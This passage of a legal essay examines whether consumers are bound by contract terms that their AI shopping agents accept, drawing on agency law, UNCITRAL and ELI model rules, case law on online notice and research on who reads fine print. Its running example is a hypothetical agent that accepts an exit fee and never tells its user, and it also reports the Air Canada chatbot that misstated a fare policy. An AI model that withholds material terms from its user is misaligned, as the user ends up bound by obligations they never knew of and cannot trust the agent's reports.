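DeMott illustrates the point with *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case from 2008. An attorney settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court would not accept this argument without further facts, because nothing the client had signed indicated that taking the fund's money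 meant approving the settlement.

Similarly, the broadband user's first three monthly payments are poor evidence that the user approved the exit fee, because the agent had told them only, "Your broadband is set up at $40 a month." But if the provider also emailed the user the contract, it could argue that a reasonable person would have opened it.

When the user learns of the fee, they cannot return the three months of internet access they have already used. LexPlug's *Wing v. Lederer*, a case summary for law students, describes a defendant who learned of unauthorised work only after it was finished and could not undo it. He did not ratify the work by keeping its benefits, since he had no real choice. The broadband user, however, can choose whether to continue into a fourth month. If they ratify the contract, they must normally accept the exit fee along with the $40 price. DeMott reports that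 most legal systems do not let a principal keep the attractive terms and reject the others, since the other party would then have a contract it never agreed to.

There is also a technical obstacle to applying ratification to AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* summarises a dispute over unsolicited advertising texts in which the court held that companies could not ratify the act of someone who was neither their agent nor claimed to be. An AI agent is legally a tool, and one that fills in a form in the user's name does not claim to be anyone's agent, so a court would have to apply ratification by analogy.

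### The agent's knowledge and the user's

Under § 8.11 of the Restatement, a human agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's work. The principal can ask to be told less, and the agent may withhold facts when a superior duty to someone else requires it. A human broker who had signed the broadband contract and reported only the monthly price would very likely have broken this rule.

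The rule is stricter if the agent has a conflict of interest. Under the Restatement, the principal's consent then excuses the agent only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed all material facts. The agent can leave out facts that the principal already knows or has indicated they don't want to know. The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course. So "don't tell me the details" can waive disclosure even when the agent has a conflict, but it can't excuse a kind of self-dealing that the user never considered. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) notes that a business which runs a shopping agent may also promote its own products or those of paying partners. If the broadband agent's operator earned a commission from the provider, a human agent in the same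 position would have had to disclose that commission.

Software cannot owe anyone a duty, so the user cannot simply invoke § 8.11 against a program. The company behind the software might owe the user a duty, depending on its terms of service, consumer law and the law of negligence.

Under § 5.03, when a court works out a principal's legal relations with an outsider, it treats the principal as having notice of any fact the agent knows or has reason to know, if that fact is material to the agent's duties. Exceptions include cases where the agent acts against its principal. This rule stops principals from gaining an advantage by staying ignorant, and it gives them a reason to choose agents who report to them.

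The law treats a customer as knowing what their human agent knows, but it also requires the agent to tell them. If a broker reads about an exit fee and says nothing, the provider can treat the customer as having known about it, and the customer can claim against the broker. If courts imputed an AI agent's knowledge to its user but gave nobody a matching duty to tell the user, the user would be treated as knowing about the fee and would have no such claim. An agent that read contracts more carefully could even leave its user worse off, because a court could then impute more knowledge to the user.

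A court that treated the agent strictly as a tool would avoid this result, because a tool has no knowledge to impute. Imputed knowledge also cannot sensibly count as the knowledge that ratification requires. An agent that exceeds its authority usually knows the terms it accepted, so if its knowledge were enough, § 4.06 would protect almost no one.

### Whether agency law is worth borrowing

Scholars disagree about how much of this law can apply to software. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform, then asks whether and how often the agent must report what it is doing or seek consent. Kolt argues that agency law and the economics of delegation identify the right problems, namely that the agent knows more than its principal, has discretion and may be disloyal. But the usual remedies of incentives,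 monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, see a closer match between computer science and law. Both computer scientists and lawyers know that instructions are always incomplete, and both have ways of keeping an agent to what its principal wants. But computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders with whom an agent deals. With the broadband contract, for example, an agent could fully meet its user's stated goal and still mislead the provider about what the user had agreed to.

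*AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on US agency law, rejects the comparison between AI agents and agents in the legal sense. It argues that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, app developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. It also argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of liability cannot deter them.

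In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging the people and companies that build and use AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. They reason that AI has no intentions, so people could otherwise escape liability under rules that require intent by delegating the act to it. Their main examples are defamation and copyright, where an outsider suffers the harm. In the broadband case, the agent's own user may need protection.

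The objections are strongest against the agent's duties. A duty to inform the user is of little use if nobody owes it, and without that duty it is unfair to treat the user as knowing what the agent knows. Actual authority is easier to apply to AI agents, because it depends mainly on what the user communicated. A court can decide what "home broadband for about $40 a month" reasonably authorised without assuming that the software has loyalties or money.

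### Acts that nobody expected

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and nobody can deny this solely because the outcome was unexpected.

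UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its official guide that the user need not be aware of each operation that follows from their instruction, and that a court need not establish the user's state of mind. To identify the user, the court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is customary in the trade. Most of these factors point to the broadband customer, although the AI company controls many of the settings. UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability. Attribution ties the output to a person, so that nobody can blame the machine, and other law determines what that person owes.

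Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party may not rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. During drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms, had they known of it from the outset. The article can apply to particular terms as well as whole contracts, so in principle a user could challenge the exit fee and keep the broadband.

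This user would probably meet neither condition. The first is objective, and broadband customers can reasonably expect a normal exit fee even if this user did not. The second would probably fail because the provider saw only an ordinary order. The user's chances would improve if the provider had detected that an AI agent was ordering and had shown it a worse contract than it showed people. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some participants thought existing rules, such as those on mistake, were enough and feared that a special rule would interfere with them.

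The European Law Institute (ELI), which proposes law reforms, has moved further toward protecting consumers. Its 2022 *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* attributed an automated decision to whoever operated the system. Its 2025 model rules on digital assistants cover consumer contracts, and Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when they depart from reasonable expectations. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), a report of the launch event, calls this limit a critical safeguard in cases of malfunction or overreach. The report does not mention any requirement that the trader knew something was wrong, which is the condition in UNCITRAL's Article 8 that consumers would find hardest to prove.

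At the same event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University objected that the rules could be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, and that some liability provisions might burden the assistants' suppliers so heavily that they discourage innovation. Tang also questioned whether the rules really depart from agency theory, since they call assistants tools but give them many agent-like features. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the institute's contribution to legal certainty but warned that some provisions might impose overly rigid obligations.

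Tang's point about traders is a good one. A provider that fulfils an ordinary order cannot inspect the customer's software. The customer usually cannot either, and the software's supplier is better placed than both to prevent errors. But Tang also objects to moving the loss to the supplier. Staudenmayer's warning, as the institute reports it, is too general to count for or against Article 22. By contrast, Twigg-Flesner, who helped to draft the rules, recommends them as a template for the UK in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* (2025).

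The outcome depends heavily on how "unexpected" is defined. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 working draft that the institute has not approved. It lets the parties define "unexpected" by the limits stated in their contract, by what was reasonable to expect, or by the objectives that the user set. Under the last definition, the broadband exit fee would not be unexpected, because the user set only a price and the agent met it.

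Three of the draft's four options for allocating the risk also require a business that wants to escape an unexpected action to notify the other side promptly, and one of the three expressly keeps the business bound if it does not. This rule would be harsh on consumers with unreported commitments, since a user cannot object to a contract term before hearing of it. The drafters acknowledge that their terms would need adjusting for consumers.

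### Two cases about software

The leading decision on contracts made by programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. B2C2 used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and Quoine's system began closing the positions of customers who appeared short of collateral. B2C2's programmer had given its software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for times when there were too few orders to calculate a price. Several trades went through at about that rate, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

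Quoine argued that the customers on the other side had made a mistake, since nobody would knowingly have paid that much. Under the doctrine it relied on, one side's mistake defeats a contract only if the other side knew of it. B2C2's program could not itself know anything, so the court looked at what the programmer knew, from the writing of the program up to the trades. The majority found that he had not set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it, or meaning to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have allowed the reversal.

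The majority's approach depended on the programs being deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Whoever wrote such a program had in effect decided beforehand how it would respond to any situation, so it made sense to examine what he knew. This doesn't work for the broadband agent. Its developer did not write a rule for choosing plans and knows nothing of this order, its output may vary from run to run, and the user supplied only a goal. A court taking the majority's approach could find that nobody on the user's side had any relevant knowledge to examine.

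*Quoine* may still help establish what the provider knew, because an order page is usually deterministic and designed by people. If the designers ticked the marketing box in advance because they knew that AI agents tend to leave such boxes alone, their knowledge could count against the provider. For AI systems generally, UNCITRAL considered a rule that would have inferred a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but it dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

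In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. After his grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's actual policy did not allow. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and it rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision is narrower than the proposition people often cite it for, that a company must honour what its AI promises.

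The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The losing party was a business that had put the chatbot on its own website. A consumer whose agent accepts an exit fee is in a different position, because the provider supplied the information and the consumer lacked it.

Neither case decides whether a consumer must perform a contract that their own AI agent made. In July 2026, Busch still described liability for an agent's unauthorised purchases as an open question, on which EU consumer law offers little specific guidance.

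### Placing a loss or finding consent

Several of these rules clearly decide only who bears a loss, not whether the user consented. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. Alexi's *Contract formation the principal and the third party* quotes a legal treatise that gives similar reasons for holding a principal to an agent's default. According to the treatise, one of two innocent parties must suffer, and the principal had the better chance to check whether the agent was trustworthy, or should absorb the loss as a cost of doing business. These are reasons to make the principal pay, but they don't show that the principal agreed.

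Rida takes the opposite view of European law, arguing that an AI agent has no will of its own and only expresses someone else's, so legally someone always consents, either the user or a representative. This explains whose act the click was. But if the agent has no will, the only person who could have consented to the exit fee is a user who never heard of it. Choosing the user because there is no other candidate attributes the agent's act to them, which is different from their consenting to it.

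Consent still matters in some parts of agency law. DeMott describes ratification as a compromise between the principal's consent and fairness to the other party. The requirement that the principal know all material facts serves consent, while time limits on ratifying mostly serve fairness. Actual authority also begins with something the principal communicated, although the reasonable-assistant standard can extend it beyond what the principal had in mind. A finding of actual authority is therefore some evidence of consent, but a court that relies on apparent authority, UETA or imputed knowledge may not have found any consent.

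In the broadband dispute, the provider would produce the order, which would count as the user's act under UETA. The user could reply that the agent exceeded its instructions. A court that saw the agent as a tool would give this little weight. A court that borrowed the idea of actual authority would probably still side with the provider if the fee was normal for a plan at that price. The user would have a stronger case if the fee was unusually high or if the agent had known the user was about to move, but the provider could then argue that it had reasonably relied on the order. In most versions of the dispute, the user pays, and no court needs to find that they accepted the fee in any sense beyond being legally bound by it.

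The user might then try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law, and the supplier's terms may restrict them.

A European consumer might have a stronger defence. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to have consumers explicitly acknowledge that they must pay, usually by clicking a button. If the seller fails to do so, the contract does not bind the consumer. Busch considers it unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement for the consumer. If it cannot, the consumer may not owe the seller anything under the contract.

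The marketing permission is harder for the provider to defend, because an agent asked only for broadband had no actual authority to grant it. The provider would have to rely on how the order appeared to it. For the arbitration clause, attributing the order to the user puts them in the same position as someone who clicked the order button in person. People who click in person seldom read arbitration clauses either, and courts enforce only some such clauses.

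## How courts treat terms that nobody read

If the law treats the agent's click as the user's own, the broadband user is in the same position as a customer who clicked "Order" without opening the terms. Courts start from the "duty to read", the rule that people who sign or accept a contract cannot later escape one of its terms by showing that they never read it. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gives the example of a customer at a car dealer who signs a document headed "contract". The customer has very likely accepted its terms, read or unread, because courts judge acceptance by what people outwardly do.

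A business cannot bind customers to terms hidden in something that does not look like a contract, because a customer who accepts it gives no outward sign of agreeing to terms. Most disputes about unread terms are therefore about whether the customer had enough warning that there were terms to read.

### From railway tickets to download buttons

Courts faced this problem early in railway cases, because passengers did not sign their tickets. In *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877), a man left a bag worth more than £24 at a station cloakroom and received a ticket that said "See back". A condition on the back limited the railway's liability to £10, and the railway lost the bag. The English Court of Appeal ordered a new trial on whether the railway had done enough to give customers notice of the condition. If it had, the limit would bind even a customer who never turned the ticket over.

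Later judges required little notice. In *Thompson v London, Midland and Scottish Railway* (1930), a relative bought an excursion ticket for a woman who could not read. The ticket referred to conditions in the company's timetable, which cost sixpence. Those conditions excluded liability for the injury she suffered on the journey, and the Court of Appeal held that the conditions bound her.

American courts faced a similar question about boxed software. Matthew Zeidenberg bought telephone listings on disc, then offered them commercially online, which the licence inside the box forbade. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg in Context* (2004), an interview, Zeidenberg and his lawyer recall that the packaging promised unlimited use of 80 million listings and mentioned the enclosed licence in a line at the bottom, in six- or seven-point type. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence in *ProCD, Incorporated,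 v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a seller may choose what counts as acceptance, and that Zeidenberg had accepted by using the software after the licence appeared on his screen. The Berkman Klein Center's case summary, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, lists the protections that made this fair in the court's view: notice that a licence existed, an opportunity to review and reject it, and a refund. Zeidenberg's lawyer later claimed that ProCD had no actual return policy.

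In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause against people who had downloaded free software by clicking a button. The clause was in licence terms that the page mentioned only further down, where users would have had to scroll to see them. The court held that a reasonably prudent user would not have known about the terms, so clicking "Download" did not show agreement to the clause.

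Fifteen years later the same court decided *Meyer v. Uber* (2017). Uber's sign-up screen had a "Register" button, with links to other ways of paying below it. Under those links, Uber stated in small type that users agreed to the linked terms by creating an account. The court enforced the arbitration clause because the screen was uncluttered and a user would have seen the notice.

### The current US test

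Where a customer did not actually know the terms, courts ask whether the customer was on inquiry notice, which means having been shown enough that a reasonable person would have known of them. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), a contract formed this way requires the website to give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the customer to do something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows assent. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) explains that courts treat continuing to use the site as acceptance because a user who objects to the terms can leave.

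Courts usually enforce terms when the user clicked a button whose only purpose was to accept them. They usually don't when the site's operator just links to the terms at the foot of a page and treats browsing the site as acceptance. Cases are harder when a single button both completes the transaction and accepts linked terms, as the button on a broadband order page might.

JustAnswer runs a website where people pay experts to answer questions. The customers in *Godun* paid $1 to $5 for an answer, and JustAnswer then enrolled them, under its terms of service, in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. When they sued, JustAnswer pointed to an arbitration clause in the same terms. Its payment page had changed over the years, so the court had to examine several versions.

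Tasha Davis's page had a "Start my trial" button, and the notice was elsewhere on the page in small gray type on a gray background. Kristie Nelson saw a later version with more legible colors, but the notice was still small and not directly above or below the button. The court found neither notice conspicuous enough. It also considered that people buying a single answer need a clear warning if they are agreeing to further charges.

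When Kseniya Godun and two others signed up for JustAnswer, they were shown a statement beginning "I agree" next to a box that was already ticked, and they clicked a button labelled "Connect now". The court held that the click did not unambiguously show assent, because JustAnswer had not told them on the page that clicking would count as agreement. It therefore did not need to decide whether they should have noticed the statement. A phrase such as "By clicking Connect now" would have told them, and the court might also have decided differently if customers had had to tick the box themselves. JustAnswer's later texts and emails did not help its case, because they arrived after the sign-up and were not obviously contractual.

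Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the court's opinion and a separate one criticising the precedents it followed. In his view, they come very close to requiring specific wording. Under ordinary contract law, assent depends only on what a reasonable person would infer from someone's conduct. He noted that the Second Circuit had accepted an "I agree" notice with no "By clicking" phrase.

*Dahdah* also applied California law, but the business won. Michael Dahdah used his phone to visit LowerMyBills, a website that refers homeowners to mortgage lenders. On the fourth page of its questionnaire he clicked a large green button labelled "Calculate". Much smaller text below the button said that by clicking it he agreed to receive promotional emails and consented to the site's terms of use, which were linked in blue. On the next page he clicked "Calculate your FREE results", above a longer notice that mentioned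 the terms again. He did not refinance. According to his complaint, more than a year later Rocket Mortgage, an affiliate of the site, called him at least eight times over four days, although his number was on a Do Not Call registry.

The Sixth Circuit sent Dahdah's lawsuit to arbitration. It called the question of conspicuous notice a close one and took his complaint about the tiny type seriously. But it accepted the notice because the fourth page was simple, the notice was directly below the button, the blue links stood out, and someone looking for a lender could expect further dealings. It then easily found assent, because the page had stated what clicking would mean. The court held that Dahdah's sworn statement that he did not know about the terms made no difference.

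Two trial judges in Michigan had already disagreed about whether LowerMyBills's notice was adequate, and other recent outcomes depend on equally small details. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, in which a divided Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause against a video subscriber. The notice included the words "By subscribing" but was in small gray type under two big red buttons. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a Pennsylvania court held that clicking "Continue" on a 2019 screen had not bound the users of a financial app. Two of the three remaining plaintiffs later clicked "I agree" on an updated screen, and the court held that this did bind them.

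A person who ordered broadband by clicking a button beside a clear notice saying "By placing this order, you agree" would probably be bound by the arbitration clause. The provider would find the marketing permission harder to defend, because under *Godun* a box that the website ticked itself carries little weight.

### Agreeing to terms in bulk

Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, gave an influential account of what customers agree to when they accept a form contract. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he argued that they specifically agree to the few terms they have discussed and to the general type of deal. In his view, they also give "blanket assent" to the unread terms, provided those terms are reasonable and do not undermine what the customer specifically agreed to.

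Llewellyn's blanket assent resembles knowingly leaving matters to someone else, except that the customer leaves them to the business on the other side of the deal. The broadband user specifically agreed to a connection at about $40 a month. The exit fee is a borderline case for Llewellyn, because such fees are common but this one greatly raises the cost of a short stay. The optional marketing permission falls outside blanket assent more clearly, because it was not part of the deal.

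Under section 211(3) of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), a standard term is not part of the agreement if the business has reason to believe that the customer would have rejected the form had they known it contained the term. A court may infer this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, contradicts what the parties expressly agreed, or defeats the main purpose of the transaction. A $150 exit fee would probably be enforceable under this rule, since a provider can assume that many customers would accept it, but a $1,000 fee on a $40 plan might not be.

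Courts have made little use of this rule. Hoffman, in *Consumers’ Unreasonable Textual Expectations* (2025), calls § 211 notoriously unsuccessful and reports that it survives mostly as a minority rule for insurance contracts.

The institute has since published a Restatement of Consumer Contracts. Weise's *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the "Totality of the Circumstances"* (2025) reproduces its main provisions. Under § 2, a standard term becomes part of a contract if the consumer assented to the transaction after receiving reasonable notice of the term, reasonable notice that the business meant to include it, and a reasonable opportunity to review it. The consumer does not have to agree to each term separately.

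Comment 14, part of the official commentary on § 2, acknowledges that consumers' consent to standard terms "is rarely informed", because the contracts are long and complex and people enter into so many of them. It concludes that procedures to secure informed consent would bring consumers little benefit and might add to their costs. It says courts should instead examine the terms afterwards and strike out any that are too one-sided to have survived if people had really been agreeing to them.

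The main doctrine courts use to refuse enforcement of grossly unfair terms is unconscionability. They generally look for unfairness both in the term and in how the business obtained agreement to it. Under the Restatement, there is a procedural defect if a reasonable consumer would not have known of the term or understood its implications, and so would not have taken it into account. Eric Posner's *Cognitive Overload in Contractual Bargaining* (2010) quotes a well-known statement of this concern from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). The court wrote that someone with little bargaining power who signs an unreasonable contract, knowing hardly anything of its terms, is unlikely to have consented to all of them.

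Defenders of standard forms think it is sensible to enforce terms that nobody read. Easterbrook argued in *Hill v. Gateway 2000* (1997) that nobody could expect cashiers to read out legal documents before ringing up sales. Most customers would not want them to. Randy Barnett's theory also supports enforcement, since it rests on visible agreement and not on what the customer read.

In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Jane Radin argues that calling the receipt of unread terms "consent" degrades the idea of consent until it covers people who did not know they were giving anything up. Radin also makes the political objection that a company can use a form to remove rights that legislatures granted, such as the right to sue, from millions of customers, none of whom voted for the change or bargained over it.

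Comment 14 concedes much of Radin's factual point, so the dispute is mostly about whether control of the terms can make up for the missing consent. Critics of the Restatement doubt that it can. Hoffman reports that some of them call it a "grand bargain", in which businesses can add terms easily and consumers get stronger protection against bad ones. Hoffman considers the notice standard sensible but worries that courts will rarely apply the protection based on consumers' reasonable expectations, as happened with § 211. If so, businesses could add terms easily while consumers went without the protection they were supposed to get in return.

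### Controlling the terms themselves

European Union law relies much less on whether the customer had notice. The 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts covers terms that the parties did not individually negotiate. Such a term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The rest of the contract remains binding if it can work without the unfair term. Terms that define the main subject of the contract or set the price are exempt from the fairness test if they are in plain, intelligible language.

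An annex lists examples of terms that may be unfair, including disproportionately high compensation from a consumer who fails to perform and terms that hinder the consumer's right to take legal action. A European court could therefore review both the broadband exit fee and the arbitration clause even if the user had read every word. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act allows courts to refuse to enforce arbitration clauses only on grounds that apply to contracts generally. The marketing box was pre-ticked, which does not count as consent under the EU's data protection rules, and an agent's failure to untick it would probably not change that.

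England has similar consumer legislation, but its judges also developed a rule that a harsh or unusual term needs more prominent notice than an ordinary one. In a 1956 case, the judge Alfred Denning remarked that some clauses would need red ink and a red hand pointing to them. *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1988) applied the idea to an advertising agency that had borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from a library and returned them about two weeks late. The delivery note set a charge of £5 a day for each one, which came to £3,783.50. The Court of Appeal held that the library had not fairly drawn attention to such a harsh term, and it allowed only a reasonable charge.

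A fairness review doesn't depend on who saw the terms, so a court can apply it unchanged to an agent's order. But the English rule depends on warning the customer, and even a conspicuous warning helps only if someone is looking at the page or the agent passes the warning on.

### When software reads the page

American courts assess a notice by how it would look to a person viewing the screen, considering its type size, its color and its distance from the button. Many AI agents instead read the page's underlying text, where gray words on a gray background are as legible as a headline, and their users may not see the page at all.

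A court could treat the agent's reading as notice to the user if it extended to software the rule that imputes a human agent's knowledge to the principal. In *Thompson*, an older analogy, a relative bought the ticket and the passenger could not have read it anyway. The seller might also have better evidence than in an ordinary case. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for making agents follow websites' terms, notes that agents can check a policy clause by clause and record their reasoning for the user or a regulator to inspect. In a lawsuit, the broadband provider could request that record and use it to prove that the agent had read about the exit fee.

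A careful agent could then leave its user worse off, as with imputed knowledge generally. JustAnswer's gray text did not bind Davis, but it might have if Davis had sent an agent that read the whole page. Businesses would also have less reason to make their terms visible.

Alternatively, a court could decide that no human was notified. Section 2 of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts requires the consumer to assent after receiving notice, and the broadband user received none before the agent placed the order. The law firm FBT Gibbons makes a related argument about unconscionability in *Contracting by Agent*. Courts usually answer complaints about standard terms by saying that the customer had an opportunity to review them, but this answer is much weaker when the customer never visited the page where the terms appeared. The firm still expects courts to be reluctant to strike out standard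 terms, which an agent's acceptance does not make any more one-sided.

Under § 2, a contract remains binding even if some of its standard terms drop out, and the consumer may choose to keep any of those terms. The broadband user could therefore keep the connection at $40 a month and reject the arbitration clause. The fixed exit fee might also drop out, although the provider could still seek compensation if the 12-month term remained. But if every order placed by an agent had this result, anyone could avoid unwelcome terms by having software click the button. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026), a note by an English law firm, objects that merchants cannot tell whether a customer is using an AI system and so should not carry the risk. It concludes that users must accept the terms as long as the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. Cripps also says that users fully control what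 they use AI for, but users who decide to send an agent have much less control over what it accepts.

A court can avoid both results by keeping the current test and asking only whether the page would have alerted a reasonable person. Under *Dahdah*, the customer's actual knowledge is already irrelevant. A clear notice would then bind both the person who clicked and the person who sent an agent, while JustAnswer's gray text would bind neither. This is probably the most workable rule for deciding who must perform a contract, because sellers can comply with it without knowing who or what is ordering. But it is a weak account of consent, because it treats a user as notified by a page that no human opened. It also doesn't help when an agent orders through a direct connection between computer systems, because there is no page to assess. FBT Gibbons observes that the records in that case may be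 strong evidence that an order went through but weak evidence of anything like traditional assent.

Reasonable notice could also come to require more as habits change, because under the Restatement it depends partly on how consumers usually behave in that type of transaction. If most people come to order broadband through agents, a line beside a button may no longer be a reasonable way to reach them, and courts might expect providers to send important terms directly to the customer. Section 2 of the Restatement already has a procedure for terms that arrive after the order. The business must say beforehand that more terms are coming, that the customer may review them and end the contract, and that staying means accepting them. The customer must be able to leave without unreasonable cost, so a provider could not charge a $150 exit fee to someone who left on first reading about it.

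European law may require more at the outset. According to Rida, an agent's click binds its user only if the agent had a valid mandate and the seller followed the required process for online contracts, which includes providing information beforehand and a chance to review and correct the order.

Agents could also weaken one excuse for not reading. Comment 14 assumes that contracts are too long and too numerous for people to protect themselves. *Anumati* includes its author's recollection of a consumer company where the median visit to the screen for accepting new terms lasted under four seconds. An agent can read the whole document in that time, so courts might eventually have less sympathy for customers who could easily have had the terms checked. But an agent's reading protects the user only if the agent acts on what it finds or reports it.

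### The agent provider's own terms

The user had probably accepted another set of terms, from the company that supplies the agent, before the agent reached the broadband provider's website. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include this sentence in a section on "dots and related agentic features": "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The terms also make users responsible for transactions the agent makes for them, and require users to set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and monitor their accounts.

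Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective that October, likewise make users responsible for all actions the service takes. The terms also advise users not to rely on those actions without independently confirming their accuracy. To follow that advice, the broadband user would have had to check the order personally, which is much of the work they had hoped to hand over.

Accepting responsibility for an agent's actions is different from consenting to them. A parent who promises to pay for anything their child breaks in a shop has not given the child permission to break things. OpenAI's clause is also a vaguer source of consent to the exit fee than Llewellyn's blanket assent. Blanket assent applies to a particular deal and excludes unreasonable terms, whereas a user accepts OpenAI's clause before anyone knows which deals the agent will make.

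The clause also doesn't settle the dispute with the broadband provider, which is not a party to it. It matters more if the user tries to recover the $150 from the AI company. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for damages as far as the law allows. They also cap total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for access in the previous six months. If a court set aside the exclusion but upheld the cap, a user who had paid $20 a month could recover at most $120.

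AI services have to meet the same notice test as other websites. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* (Goldman, 2026) discusses *Skaggs v. X.ai*, an August 2026 decision about the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok's sign-up screen showed four ways to register, then a line for people who already had an account, and only then the notice about terms. The court thought a new user would stop reading at the line about existing accounts. It found the notice too inconspicuous and refused to enforce a clause on where customers could sue. Goldman considers the defects easy to fix, so the decision is unlikely to protect users of AI services for long.

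Later changes to the terms can cause further trouble. Anthropic's terms treat continued use after the company posts an update as agreement to it. Goldman also reports on *Trimble v. Entrata*, in which the Fourth Circuit considered a rent-payment website that could change its terms at any time without notifying users. The court held that this made the company's promise to arbitrate illusory under Maryland law, because the company could escape it whenever it liked. The ruling concerned only an arbitration clause, and other states' laws may differ.

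Agent providers don't have to put all the risk on users. The Loyal Agents project, which compared AI companies' consumer terms in April 2026, points out that a business building an agent on someone else's model can accept limited duties to its customers even if the model's supplier does not. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, report that some providers of shopping and booking agents already describe themselves in their terms as the customer's legal agent. They suggest that others may prefer to be independent contractors because a legal agent's duties are so demanding. A customer whose provider had agreed to be their legal agent could hold the provider responsible for the failure to mention the exit fee.

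## What disclosure experiments imply for an agent's reports

The broadband agent never mentioned the exit fee, and the obvious remedy is to make agents tell their users more. Lawmakers have tried the same remedy on sellers for decades, but researchers have found that nearly all customers ignore the terms a business shows them. A fuller report from the agent would help only if users read it.

### Who opens the terms

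Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the software licence agreement. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

The 2009 working paper by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, which used a slightly smaller sample, describes the method in detail. A research company recruited American households that agreed to install a program recording every web page they visited and for how long. The sample left out companies that made buyers accept the licence at checkout, so anyone who opened a licence did so by choice. Some people visit software sites for a repair file or a manual, so the researchers tried three definitions of a shopper: someone who viewed two pages, someone who viewed five, and someone who began to pay. They counted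 a licence as read if it stayed open for one second. Even by that generous standard and the loosest definition of a shopper, people opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. The median reader spent 29 seconds on a text that would take 8 to 10 minutes to read.

These figures undermine the popular "informed minority" argument for leaving standard terms alone, which holds that a few careful readers protect everyone else. If enough customers would refuse to buy because of a harsh term, a seller that cannot tell readers from non-readers has to drop the term for all of them. In one numerical example, about a third of customers had to be informed for this to work. Bakos and colleagues estimated that a software company would do better to lose every reader than to add one favourable term, a promise of maintenance and support. They do not conclude that software licences are unfair,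 since companies may also worry about their reputations.

Agents could revive the argument, because software can open every contract. If a third of broadband orders came from agents that turned down plans with high exit fees, providers would have a reason to lower the fees. But the broadband user's instruction mentioned only a price, and an agent that reads the exit fee and orders anyway puts no pressure on the provider to lower it.

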